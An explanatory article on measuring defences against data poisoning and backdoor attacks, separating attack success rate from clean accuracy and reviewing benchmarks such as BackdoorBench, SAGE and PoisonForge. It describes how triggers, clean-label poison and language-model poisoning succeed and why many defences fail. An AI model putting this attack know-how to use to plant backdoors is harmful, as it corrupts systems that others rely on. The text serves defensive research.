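# Measuring protection separately from accuracy in defences against data poisoning

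## Data poisoning, defences against it, and the two quantities to be measured

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker changes or adds training examples so that the finished machine-learning model misbehaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need access to the model. Anyone who can put images on a website that developers scrape, or who labels data for a contractor, may be able to do it. According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the first known poisoning attack was in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. NIST also lists a few cases from outside the laboratory, including one in which attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to mistrain its spam filter.

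A defence against data poisoning has to stop the attack and leave a model that still does its ordinary work well. Success at one is little evidence of success at the other, and researchers can easily mistake a measurement of one for a measurement of both. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes (such as "truck" for a photo or "positive" for a film review), and the measurements are easiest to follow there.

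### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want to make the model worse at everything. NIST calls this an availability attack, because a bad enough model is unusable. In an early example, the attacker sent spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, so the filter came to associate those words with spam and blocked good messages. The crudest method is label flipping, which means giving training examples the wrong labels. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusager, 2026) tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using 8,000 training images and 2,000 test images. When 20% of the labels were wrong, the accuracy of a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. A random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, lost less than one percentage point.

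A targeted attack changes a model's answers on chosen inputs, which may be a single photograph or a whole category, and leaves its other answers alone. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, relabelled 48 recordings of trucks as cars in a collection of about 9,600 recordings of street traffic. The resulting model classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks make up only 2.7% of the collection, so if the other classes are unharmed, misclassifying every truck can lower overall accuracy by at most about 2.7 points. This limit is arithmetic and doesn't depend on the experiment, which was small, with one compact network and three training runs per setting. It is a little odd that overall accuracy did not fall at all, because a model that had recognised most trucks should have lost a couple of points.

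The attacker's remaining option is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In images, the trigger may be a small patch or a faint pattern over the whole picture. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that a text trigger may be a word, a sentence or even a style of writing. The attacker must be able to poison the training data and later present the trigger to the finished model. Khan and Abusager planted backdoors in the classifiers they had used for label flipping. They stamped a white square of three by three pixels in the corner of some training images and relabelled those images as the digit 0. With 20% of the data poisoned, the logistic regression was 89.80% accurate, a quarter of a point below normal, and classified 98.84% of stamped test images as 0. Label flipping at the same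 dose had lowered its accuracy by seven points, so somebody who watched only accuracy would have missed the backdoor despite catching the flipped labels.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. It is a poor guide to an attack's strength. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) planted one backdoor by poisoning only 25 of the 50,000 training images (0.05%) in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its carefully optimised trigger still worked on about three quarters of test images. The rate also depends on which data are counted. Dahme's 48 recordings were 0.5% of the whole collection but about 26% of the truck recordings available for training.

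It also matters whether the attacker can change labels. Dirty-label poison carries a false label, like the stamped digits that Khan and Abusager called 0. In clean-label poison, the attacker alters only the content and leaves the correct label. Clean-label poison is harder to spot by eye and more realistic where someone other than the attacker does the labelling, but according to NIST it usually takes more poisoned examples. Alex and colleagues' results fit this. When they blended random noise into 1% of the images and changed the labels, the backdoor worked 99.99% of the time. When they blended in sinusoidal stripes at the same strength and rate but left the labels correct, it worked 18.90% of the time.

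### Where defences act

A defender can intervene before, during or after training. Before training, the obvious option is to filter the data. One old method checks whether adding each example to the training set lowers the model's accuracy, and discards the examples that do. This method suits availability attacks, but a well-made backdoor example would pass because it doesn't lower accuracy.

Other defences change the training itself. One example is *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, which has two stages, as described in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). Models tend to learn a trigger quickly because it is an easy cue, so the defender first picks out the examples on which the model's error is unusually low early in training. Later, the defender trains the model to increase its error on those examples, to break the link between the trigger and the attacker's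 answer.

After training, the defender can inspect the model or repair it. Neural Cleanse, an inspection method, searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every image to a given class, and does this for each class. If one class needs a far smaller pattern than the others, the defender has probably found a trigger. Repair is called purification. The defender fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further, usually on clean data), prunes suspicious units or tries to make the model unlearn the poison. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% of the defences act after training and 33% during it, while few filter the data beforehand.

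### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers correspond to the defender's two jobs. Clean accuracy measures ordinary performance, on test inputs with no trigger:

clean accuracy = ordinary test inputs classified correctly ÷ all ordinary test inputs

The attack success rate, or ASR, measures how often the attacker gets the intended result. For a backdoor, the tester adds the trigger to test inputs and counts:

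ASR = triggered inputs that the model puts in the target class ÷ all triggered inputs whose true class is not the target class

For a targeted attack without a trigger, the ASR is the share of the chosen inputs for which the model gives the attacker's answer. A lower ASR is better for the defender in both cases.

The restriction in the second formula keeps correct answers from counting as successful attacks. Suppose the target class is "dog" and a tenth of the test images show dogs. Without the restriction, a perfect model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10%, because it would correctly answer "dog" for those images with or without the trigger. The distortion is much larger when most of the data belongs to the target class. Cars make up 84% of Dahme's recordings, so with "car" as the target, a model with no backdoor could score about 84% without the restriction. Even with the restriction,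 such a model's ASR is not exactly zero, because any model sometimes mistakes other classes for the target.

Researchers have reported the two measures separately almost from the start. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) reports both, but counts an attack as successful only if the model gives the attacker's answer with a probability above 0.85, as a face-recognition system might require. An ASR under that rule can be lower than one that counts the attacker's answer at any probability, so the two are not directly comparable.

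An invented example shows why a defender needs both numbers. A test set contains 10,000 images of animals, 1,000 in each of ten classes. An attacker has planted a backdoor that makes the model label any image with a yellow square as "dog". The tester measures clean accuracy on all 10,000 images without the square, then measures the attack success rate (ASR) on the 9,000 images that do not show dogs, with the square added.

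| Model | Correct, of 10,000 ordinary images | Clean accuracy | "Dog", of 9,000 stamped images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 9,200 | 92% | 8,820 | 98% |
| Defence A | 9,200 | 92% | 8,820 | 98% |
| Defence B | 1,050 | 10.5% | 18 | 0.2% |
| Defence C | 9,000 | 90% | 180 | 2% |

Defence A does nothing. Defence B has damaged the model so badly that it answers "horse" to nearly everything, and so almost never answers "dog". Defence C works, but lowers clean accuracy by two points. Someone who ranked the three by clean accuracy would pick A, and someone who ranked them by ASR would pick B. B offers no real safety, because its ASR is low only because the model happens to answer "horse". If it answered "dog" to nearly everything instead, the ASR would be close to 100%.

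All of this happens with real defences. Alex and colleagues tested several on CIFAR-10 against seven backdoor attacks, one at a time. On average, the undefended models had a clean accuracy of 91.89% and an ASR of 79.20%. With a version of Anti-Backdoor Learning, the figures were 91.14% and 81.34%, which matches the pattern of defence A. Frequency Analysis, which discards training images whose frequency patterns look artificial, reduced the ASR to 9.90% and clean accuracy to 33.24%, which is close to B. Their own method, BaDLoss, had a clean accuracy of 85.05% and an ASR of 4.02%. When they ran all seven attacks at once, Frequency Analysis left a model with 9.84% accuracy, no better than guessing among ten classes. That model's ASR was zero for three of the triggers and above 65% for two others.

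A low ASR and high clean accuracy don't show that a defence restores the correct answer on triggered inputs. A model that no longer classifies a stamped picture of a cat as "dog" may classify it as "frog" instead. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, therefore also measures robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model classifies correctly. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines the same quantity for text and calls it poisoned accuracy. In the BackdoorBench results, a fall in ASR mostly came with a matching rise in robust accuracy, so the gap between stopping the attack and restoring the correct answer is often small, but a tester has to measure it to know. Some researchers instead combine ASR and clean accuracy into a single score.

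### When lost accuracy is the attack

The distinction between protection and accuracy does not hold for availability attacks, in which the attacker uses no trigger, targets no particular inputs, and aims only to lower accuracy. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, state that they use the same measure for protection against these attacks as for performance. They count a defence as successful if the model's accuracy approaches that of a model retrained without the poison.

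The comparison with an unpoisoned run is essential, because an accuracy figure means nothing by itself here. In Khan and Abusager's experiments, a random forest trained on digits with 20% wrong labels scored 94.00%. A linear classifier trained on perfectly clean pictures of clothing scored 76.65%. Only the same model, trained by the same recipe on the same data without the poison, shows how much the attacker took. The natural measure of protection is then the share of the loss that the defence gives back:

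share recovered = (accuracy with the defence − accuracy when poisoned) ÷ (accuracy without poison − accuracy when poisoned)

Pawelczyk and colleagues poisoned 1,250 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell to 69.62%. They then tested several machine unlearning methods, which try to remove the influence of given examples without retraining from scratch, and gave each one a complete list of the poisoned images. The simplest method just continues training on the remaining clean data. After ten passes through that data, accuracy reached 86.69%, compared with 89.24% for retraining without the poison. The method recovered 17.07 of the 19.62 percentage points lost, or about 87%.

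The other 2.55 points may come from poison that the method failed to remove or from damage that the method itself did, and accuracy alone does not show which. The problem is clearer with another method in the same comparison, which continues training only the last layers of the network. It ended at 63.80%, below the poisoned model it was supposed to repair. Separating the two explanations requires applying the same repair to a model that was never poisoned. A good result here also does not carry over to other kinds of poison. Continued training on clean data, which did so well against lost accuracy, typically failed to remove targeted poison even while the model's accuracy stayed competitive.

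The attack may also have done no harm to begin with. With 20% wrong labels, the random forest lost 0.20 percentage points of accuracy on the clothing pictures, which is four images out of 2,000 and less than it lost with 5% wrong labels. A defence tested there would appear to restore nearly all the accuracy even if it did nothing. Backdoor tests can have the same problem. On a set of German traffic signs, one of Alex and colleagues' triggers, a single altered pixel, had an ASR of 1.00% with no defence.

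### Which attacker, at what cost, measured by whom

A claim that a defence works is incomplete without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what the defender has to work with. In Alex and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can view and alter part of the training data and nothing else, while the defender controls the training and has 250 examples known to be clean. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes attackers who edit a language model's weights directly or publish a poisoned add-on for others to download, and a defence that filters training data cannot stop either.

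Any evidence for a defence, whether experiment, proof or expert opinion, has to be judged by which attacker the defence protects against, what is lost in exchange, and who measured the result. All three matter in interpreting BaDLoss's ASR of 4.02%. The attacks in that test took no account of the defence, and Alex and colleagues concede that an informed attacker (one mounting an adaptive attack) could craft poison that BaDLoss would treat as ordinary data. The method discarded 40% of the training images to remove poison that made up a few per cent at most, and accuracy fell by nearly seven points. Alex and colleagues invented BaDLoss and took these measurements themselves. The version of Anti-Backdoor Learning that did so badly in the same test was their own adaptation. They had found its unlearning stage unstable and replaced it with deletion and retraining. The 2025 survey, by contrast,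 reports that the original method produces models that behave as though their training data had been clean.

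## Benchmark experiments with standard attacks

Benchmarks are meant to settle disagreements like the one over Anti-Backdoor Learning by testing many defences in the same way. The tester fixes the attacks, datasets, model architectures and poisoning rates in advance. For each combination, they poison the data, train a model with no defence, and measure its clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Then they apply the defence, either to the poisoned data or to the finished model, and measure clean accuracy and ASR again.

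BackdoorBench, first released in 2022, is a widely used test bed of this kind. It has 16 attacks, five poisoning rates and a public leaderboard that lists each poisoned model's accuracy before and after each defence. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, found 252 papers that cite BackdoorBench and read in full the 48 that propose a defence against backdoors already in a model. Thirteen of the 48 reused its ready-made poisoned models. Sharing models saves work and makes results comparable, but also spreads mistakes, including a faulty learning-rate setting that affects three of the 16 attacks.

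A benchmark with fixed attacks can show that a defence fails. If a known trigger still works 90% of the time after the defence, an attacker can use that trigger. A good result is weaker evidence, because it covers only the attacks, models and poisoning rates tested. Those attacks are not a random sample of the ones a defender will face, and attackers can see which attacks the benchmark includes and use a different one. Adding more fixed attacks makes the benchmark harder to pass, but it can't show that a defence will hold against a new attack.

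### The same attack in different tests

Small changes to a test can make an attack look strong or weak. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) studied attacks rather than defences in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* They rebuilt the original experiments for four poisoning methods, then changed one element at a time, with 100 trials per setting. One method, feature collision, alters training images so that the network's internal representation of them nearly matches that of the target image. It worked 92% of the time in the original conditions, but 51% when training included random flips and crops of the images, which is standard practice. A related method, convex polytope, fell from 88% to 19%.

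Other changes mattered as much. A hidden-trigger backdoor worked 69% of the time on a variant of the older AlexNet architecture and as little as 18% of the time on ResNet-18. Feature collision worked only 7% of the time when the target photograph was a mirror image of the one the attacker had prepared for. Schwarzschild and colleagues also held the poisoning rate at 1% while changing the size of the training set, and success rates moved in no consistent direction, so equal poisoning rates on two datasets do not mean equally strong attacks.

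Ordinary training choices can stop a poisoning attack on their own, so someone testing a defence may wrongly credit it with the protection. To prevent this, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) published a standard benchmark with random targets, a common limit on how much the attacker may alter each image, and shared training recipes. Results under it still differ. Gradient matching is an attack whose poisoned images push the model's weights in the direction the attacker wants. In the 2021 benchmark, it succeeded in 26% of trials on models trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) followed the same benchmark in *SAGE*, with the same 500 poisoned images and limit on alterations, and the attack succeeded in 75% of trials. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of models, since the 2021 figure is an average over three architectures and the later one is for ResNet-18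 alone.

### A comparison of about 15 defences

The survey of 183 papers by Abad and colleagues has an experimental half, which is one of the broadest comparisons of backdoor defences. They chose about 15 defences that had public, working code and covered the main types. They ran them against five attacks:

- BadNets, which stamps a small patch on the image
- Blended, which lays a faint second image over the first
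- WaNet, which warps the image slightly
- AdvDoor, which adds a pattern computed to mislead the model
- Narcissus, a clean-label attack from 2023.

The datasets were MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes). The four architectures were three convolutional networks and one vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The experiments used poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and also included runs with no attack. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time.

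The table gives some of the CIFAR-100 results, averaged over architectures and attacks. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | What it does | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, 0.5% poison | ASR, 0.5% poison | Clean accuracy, 5% poison | ASR, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | repairs the model, using ideas from adversarial attacks | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 17.4 |
| Metasift | picks out a clean subset of the data | 12.6 | 12.6 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 47.5 |
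| I-BAU | makes the model unlearn likely triggers | 39.6 | 39.4 | 24.6 | 38.6 | 25.9 |
| Trap and Replace | traps the backdoor in one part of the network and replaces that part | 55.3 | 55.2 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 17.9 |
| NAD | retrains the model to imitate a cleaner copy | 68.3 | 65.1 | 32.0 | 61.8 | 20.5 |
| PDB | plants a harmless backdoor to override the attacker's | 71.6 | 64.6 | 34.3 | 62.2 | 22.0 |
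| BadExpert | flags triggered inputs as they arrive | 82.4 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 82.2 | 87.9 |

AIBD has a perfect ASR of 0% at 0.5% poisoning, but its clean accuracy is 3.5%, where random guessing among 100 classes would score 1%, so the model is useless. BadExpert has a clean accuracy of 82.2% at 5% poisoning, but attacks still succeed 87.9% of the time. With no defence, the five attacks succeeded about 74% of the time on average, so BadExpert shows no sign of protecting the model.

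NAD and PDB have the best combination of the two measures, although an ASR of 20% or more is hardly safe. Surprisingly, both have a lower ASR at 5% poisoning than at 0.5%, probably because Narcissus is not included in the average at the higher rates. Narcissus poisons only images in the target class, which make up just 1% of CIFAR-100, so it cannot reach those rates.

In the runs with no attack, many defences reduced the accuracy of models that had never been poisoned. Without a defence, these models had an average clean accuracy of 79.9%. The average was about 12 points lower with NAD and about 40 points lower with I-BAU. These differences are rough because the averages leave out failed runs, so each defence may cover a slightly different mix of models. That may also be why BadExpert's average was higher than the undefended one, but it could not explain a loss of 40 points. Defenders usually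 don't know whether their data is poisoned, so they have to accept this loss whether or not it is.

On ImageNet-1K, most of the defences failed. AIBD, PDB and a clustering method did not finish within the ten hours allowed. I-BAU left models with 1% to 2% accuracy. NAD left them with 0.1%, equivalent to random guessing among 1,000 classes, but its ASR was about 50%, even in the runs with no attack. These models probably give the same answer for every input, and that answer is the target class in about half of the runs. Only Metasift did well, matching the undefended models' clean accuracy of about 71% with an ASR of at most 1.4%. On CIFAR-100, with the same default settings, it had been one of the most destructive defences.

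The ASR also depended on the architecture. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace reduced it to about 7% for DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% for the vision transformer.

The results by trigger show that a defence can pass an older benchmark but fail against a newer attack. On CIFAR-100, NAD and PDB reduced the ASR to 1% or less for simple triggers such as patches, with clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. A tester who used only BadNets would have judged both successful, but neither stopped Narcissus. The defences with the lowest ASR against Narcissus, AIBD and Metasift, had single-digit accuracy. Trap and Replace gave the most usable result, with an ASR of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%. Abad and colleagues saw the same pattern in methods that only inspect a model for a backdoor. These methods caught successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks but missed successful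 Narcissus attacks.

Most papers report a single run of each experiment or an average without its spread, which can mislead. Abad and colleagues ran BadNets at 0.5% poisoning ten times on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied widely for more than half of them, so a single good run of such a defence may be luck.

Accuracy can also be unstable. Xu and colleagues tested Fine-mixing, a defence for language models that blends the poisoned model's weights with those of the original pre-trained model and then fine-tunes the result on clean examples. They ran it three times on a model with seven billion parameters, with a different random draw of clean examples each time. The defence removed the backdoor in all three runs, but accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell by 8.60 percentage points in one run and rose by 0.45 and 0.70 points in the other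 two. A paper that reported only one run could have given any of these figures as the defence's effect on accuracy.

### Tuning to the benchmark

Every defence has hyperparameters, settings chosen before running it, such as a learning rate or the number of units to prune. These can matter more than the choice of defence. In Xu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with BadNets, plain fine-tuning on clean data left an average ASR of 85.6% at a learning rate of 0.01, 61.3% at 0.02 and 1.8% at 0.05. Two papers that used different learning rates could therefore honestly disagree about whether fine-tuning works.

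Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the default settings in its published code. They argue that this is the only fair and realistic choice, since few of the original papers explain how to choose settings for an unfamiliar case. They also concede that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. Metasift's default, according to Han and colleagues, is to select 1,000 images. That is 100 images per class in CIFAR-10 and only ten in CIFAR-100, so the same default is a different defence on each dataset. (This can't be the whole explanation for Metasift's results, because on ImageNet-1K the default would be one image per class.)

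The alternative is to tune each defence for each test. This is fair if every defence gets the same effort, but researchers who propose a new defence have a reason to tune it more than its rivals. Tuned results also show how well a defence can work when the user knows the right settings, whereas default results show what a user would get by downloading the code and running it. A failure at default settings is therefore good evidence against the defence as published, but weaker evidence against the underlying method.

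To measure how well the defaults carry over, Abad and colleagues introduced the Mean Absolute Difference Score, or MADS. They take one experiment, meaning one combination of attack, model and poisoning rate, and compare the defence's ASR on the different datasets:

spread in one experiment = average over datasets of | ASR on that dataset − mean ASR over all datasets |

MADS = average of these spreads over all experiments

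If a defence left an ASR of 0% on MNIST, 30% on CIFAR-100 and 90% on ImageNet-1K, the mean would be 40%. The differences from the mean would be 40, 10 and 50 points, and the spread, which is their average, would be 33.3 points. A lower MADS means that the ASR depends less on the dataset.

A low MADS is not evidence of protection, because a defence with an ASR of 95% on every dataset would have a perfect score of zero. MADS also does not measure accuracy. Only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB came close to zero. On ImageNet-1K, I-BAU destroyed the models, Trap and Replace left them with about 14% accuracy, and PDB produced no result. The more informative finding is that results for most of the other defences varied widely between datasets, so a good result on one dataset is little evidence of a good result on another.

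Tuning is a more serious problem when the tester chooses settings based on the attack success rate (ASR) on the test set. Measuring the ASR requires the attacker's trigger, which a real defender doesn't have. A defender who had the trigger could train the model to ignore it.

This happens in BackdoorBench's version of Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which removes the units in a network that seem most likely to carry a backdoor. A threshold determines how many units it removes. BackdoorBench's code uses the ASR on the test set to choose the threshold, subject to a limit on how much accuracy may fall. Xu and colleagues replaced this with a rule that a real defender could follow, because it never uses the ASR. They then applied ANP to a model that had never been poisoned. Its accuracy fell by 2.49 percentage points with the original rule and by 6.44 with the realistic one. For models trained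 by the recipe for another attack, WaNet, the drop similarly rose from 1.78 to 6.79 points. Before running the comparison, Xu and colleagues had predicted that the two rules would agree to within a point.

The extra information had therefore hidden more than half of the loss of accuracy. It can also affect protection. In separate experiments, Xu and colleagues gave ANP only a limit on lost accuracy, and it pruned too little, leaving an ASR of 50.9%. In BackdoorBench's pipeline, ANP had reduced the ASR of BadNets to 5% or less in all 11 runs. The two setups also differ in architecture and poisoning rate, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

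### Averages and worst cases

An ASR is nearly always an average, usually over randomly chosen targets when the attack is targeted. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much success varied between attacks. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes and used gradient matching to try to get each image misclassified as each of the other nine classes. They ran each of these 900 attacks eight times with 1% of the data poisoned. The average ASR was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time.

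They could partly predict which images would be vulnerable without running any attack. They trained 100 clean models for 40 epochs (passes through the training data) and recorded how often each image was classified correctly along the way:

ergodic prediction accuracy = correct classifications of the image ÷ (number of models × number of epochs)

Among images of planes, the 50 with the highest scores had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 47.28%, and the 50 with the lowest had 93.83%. Higher scores also predicted lower ASR on a second architecture, but not on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where some of the images with the lowest scores were the hardest to attack. The study leaves out backdoors because the difficulty of a backdoor attack depends mostly on the trigger.

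Which targets count as the worst case depends on the question. Xu, Zhang and colleagues recommend testing an attack on the hardest targets to find its limits. A defender should worry about the easiest targets, because an attacker who can choose will pick those. Suppose that two defences both reduce the average ASR over 100 targets to 10%. With the first, the attack has a 10% chance of succeeding on each target. With the second, it always succeeds on ten targets and never on the other 90. An attacker who knows which targets are weak will succeed every time against the second defence.

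Some targets are easy because the clean model already gives the wrong answer the attacker wants. Xu, Zhang and colleagues listed 9,000 pairs of an image and a wrong class, and the clean model chose that wrong class in 1,135 of them. Removing every poisoned example would not correct these errors, so a tester should exclude these pairs before judging a defence.

Language models have a similar gap between the average and the worst case, although there it comes from the attacker's design as well as the target. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, built a benchmark in which the attacker wants the model to insert certain content whenever it performs a certain task. For example, it might mention Guatemala in every poem. There is no trigger, since the task itself brings out the behaviour. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 ordinary examples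 and 10 poisoned ones. They varied four things:

- the kind of content (a year, an animal, a place or a person's name)
- whether it was one fixed term or anything from a category
- whether each poisoned example mentioned it once or five times
- the length of the text (about 100, 500 or 1,000 words).

The ASR here is the share of outputs on the target task that contain the attacker's content. For poems of medium length, the average ASR over all models and designs was 38.8%. Yet for 11 of the 12 models, at least one design had an ASR above 70%, so an evaluation that tried only one design could easily have missed the danger. The most vulnerable model, Qwen-3-8B, had an average of 46.5% and a maximum of 91.5%. Using five mentions per example instead of one roughly doubled the ASR, while model size made little difference.

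Two further measurements replace clean accuracy. The first is the spillover rate, the share of outputs on unrelated tasks that contain the attacker's content, which averaged 0.47%. The second is the change in scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which averaged one percentage point.

PoisonForge measures how vulnerable models are, and Sun and colleagues leave the testing of defences to later work. Most of their experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and its average ASR was 43.1%. When they trained all the weights, the ASR was 4.7%, with similar general performance. They think the poison has less influence when training spreads its changes over the whole model, but full training also used a learning rate ten times lower, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Whatever the cause, this routine change in training made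 a bigger difference than many defences do. A later test that changed the training method while adding a defence would attribute the effects of both to the defence.

### Reporting more than two numbers

A defence that filters the training data can also be judged by the data it removes. Han and colleagues designed SAGE for a defender who has verified a few training examples, some clean and some poisoned. On CIFAR-10, they used 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned ones. SAGE compares every other training image with these 22 and discards it if it is closer to the poisoned ones. Besides ASR and clean accuracy, Han and colleagues report how many images each defence removed and how many of those were poisoned.

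The table shows their results for gradient matching at a medium limit on alterations, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. EPIC and Deep k-NN are earlier filtering methods that do not need verified examples.

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy | Images removed | Poisoned images among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 94.86% | 0 | 0 |
| SAGE | 5% | 89.86% | 897 | 480 |
| EPIC | 5% | 87.94% | 20,174 | 60 |
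| Deep k-NN | 10% | 90.07% | 225 | 39 |

SAGE and EPIC have the same ASR, and their clean accuracy differs by only two points, but their removal counts are very different. SAGE found nearly all of the poison and discarded less than 2% of the data, while EPIC discarded 40% of the data and left most of the poison in place. EPIC's low ASR did not come from finding the poison, so a defender might reasonably trust it less on another dataset.

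Each ASR in this table comes from 20 trials, so 5% means the attack worked once. SAGE's ASR was 0% against two targeted attacks, Feature Collision and Bullseye Polytope, but no successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. At the smallest limit on alterations, Feature Collision worked in 15% of trials even with no defence, so Metasift's ASR of 15% was no improvement.

Against backdoors, the results were less clear. SAGE reduced the ASR of Narcissus from 91.2% to 13.1%, with a clean accuracy of 92.8%. Three versions of another attack, Wicked Oddities, still had ASRs between 27% and 46% with SAGE. FLARE, a rival method, reduced the ASR of all four backdoors to about 10% or less, but its clean accuracy was between 46% and 55%. These standard attacks were not adapted to SAGE, and the comparison comes from SAGE's inventors. SAGE also has an advantage over most of its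 rivals because it starts with two images known to be poisoned.

Even these fuller figures don't explain the drop in accuracy. Deep k-NN removed 225 images, less than half a per cent of the data, yet clean accuracy was nearly five points lower than with no defence. Removing so few images should not lower accuracy that much, so some of the drop probably comes from another difference in how the models were trained. A control that was never poisoned could confirm this.

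## Combined scores and tests on models that were never poisoned

It is awkward to rank defences by two numbers, so many researchers combine the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy into one. The usual formula is the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*:

DER = ½ × [max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1]

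Each fall is the poisoned model's score before the defence minus its score after, written as a fraction, so a fall of 90 percentage points is 0.90. The expression max(0, x) equals x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The DER is 1 for a defence that cuts the ASR from 100% to zero without reducing accuracy, and 0.5 for a defence that changes neither.

### Different defences with the same rating

Suppose that an undefended model has an ASR of 95%. One defence lowers it by 90 points, to 5%, but also takes 20 points of clean accuracy. Another lowers it by only 70 points, to 25%, and takes no accuracy. Their ratings are identical:

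½ × (0.90 − 0.20 + 1) = 0.85

½ × (0.70 − 0 + 1) = 0.85

The formula gives a point of ASR the same weight as a point of accuracy, whatever the model is for. Equal weighting would probably suit neither the operator of a face-recognition lock nor someone sorting holiday photos.

Zhu and colleagues' own results contain a near-tie of this kind. They tested defences on CIFAR-10 against LF, a backdoor with a low-frequency trigger. The undefended model had a clean accuracy of 93.01% and an ASR of 99.06%. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) reduced the ASR to 0.86% but also lowered accuracy to 71.68%. Fine-pruning, which removes units that are rarely active on clean data and then fine-tunes the model, kept accuracy at 92.05% but left an ASR of 21.32%. ABL received a rating of 0.8844 and fine-pruning 0.8839.

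A useless model can also get a respectable rating. In the invented example of the yellow square, defence B left a model that answered "horse" to nearly everything. Its DER is 0.58, which is higher than the 0.50 of defence A, which did nothing. The problem is worse on hard datasets, where there is less accuracy to lose. On Tiny ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues' undefended models had an average accuracy of 56.35% and an average ASR of 89.64%. A defence that reduced accuracy to chance and ASR to zero in all of them would have had an average DER of about 0.67. That is higher than the 0.63 of I-BAU, which kept accuracy at 52.42% but left an ASR of 60.54%.

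The score also depends on the strength of the attack. One version of BadNets had an ASR of only 27.81% on Tiny ImageNet with no defence, so even a perfect defence could not have scored above 0.64. Zhu and colleagues' own method, FT-SAM, cut that ASR to 2.09% and scored 0.61. A score of 0.61 against a strong attack would mean that the defence had mostly failed.

Researchers still use the DER. *BackdoorBench* compares attacks and defences with it, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses it alone to summarise each result. That paper also chooses its own method's operating point by the highest DER, which a real defender could not do because they would not have the attacker's trigger. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, its best online method had an average DER of 0.63. Doing nothing scores 0.50 on this scale, so 0.63 does not mean the method was 63% effective.

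### Capping the loss of accuracy

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, avoid the exchange rate. They allow accuracy to fall by at most two percentage points, so a model that starts at 95% may not fall below 93%, and report the lowest ASR the defence reaches within that limit. They count a model as repaired only if its ASR is 5% or less. They measure accuracy and ASR at regular intervals while the defence runs, and stop it when accuracy falls too far.

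Under this rule, the two defences with a DER of 0.85 no longer tie, and neither final model counts as repaired. One defence lowers accuracy by 20 points, which exceeds the limit. The other doesn't lower accuracy but leaves an ASR of 25%.

Lukas and Kerschbaum tested five defences against six attacks on CIFAR-10, with trusted images amounting to 1% of the training data. The defence that did best was their own, which left an ASR of 4% or less in every case. Fine-tuning with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, left between 6% and 64%. Fine-pruning left 95% or more for three of the attacks. Each figure comes from a single run. They tuned every defence by poisoning a model themselves with a known trigger and choosing the settings that worked best on it, which a real defender could also do.

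Whether a defence passes depends on how much accuracy it is allowed to lose. Fully repairing CLIP, a larger model that links images with text, lowered its accuracy by up to eight points, so a defence could fail with a two-point limit and pass with a ten-point one. Lukas and Kerschbaum therefore also plot accuracy against ASR over the whole run, so that readers can apply their own limit. They knew of no other paper on backdoor defences that stated a limit.

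A capped score still has another problem in common with the DER, because both measure the loss of accuracy from whatever level the poisoned model started at.

### Why lost accuracy is not the price of removal

*BackdoorBench* compares defended models with undefended poisoned ones and concludes that most defences work without a large decline in clean accuracy. Removing the backdoor may cause some of the decline, but at least two other factors can affect clean accuracy. The defence may damage every model, poisoned or not, because pruning removes useful units and fine-tuning on a few images can make a model less accurate on others. The poisoned model may also have been badly trained, in which case extra training improves it and hides some of the damage.

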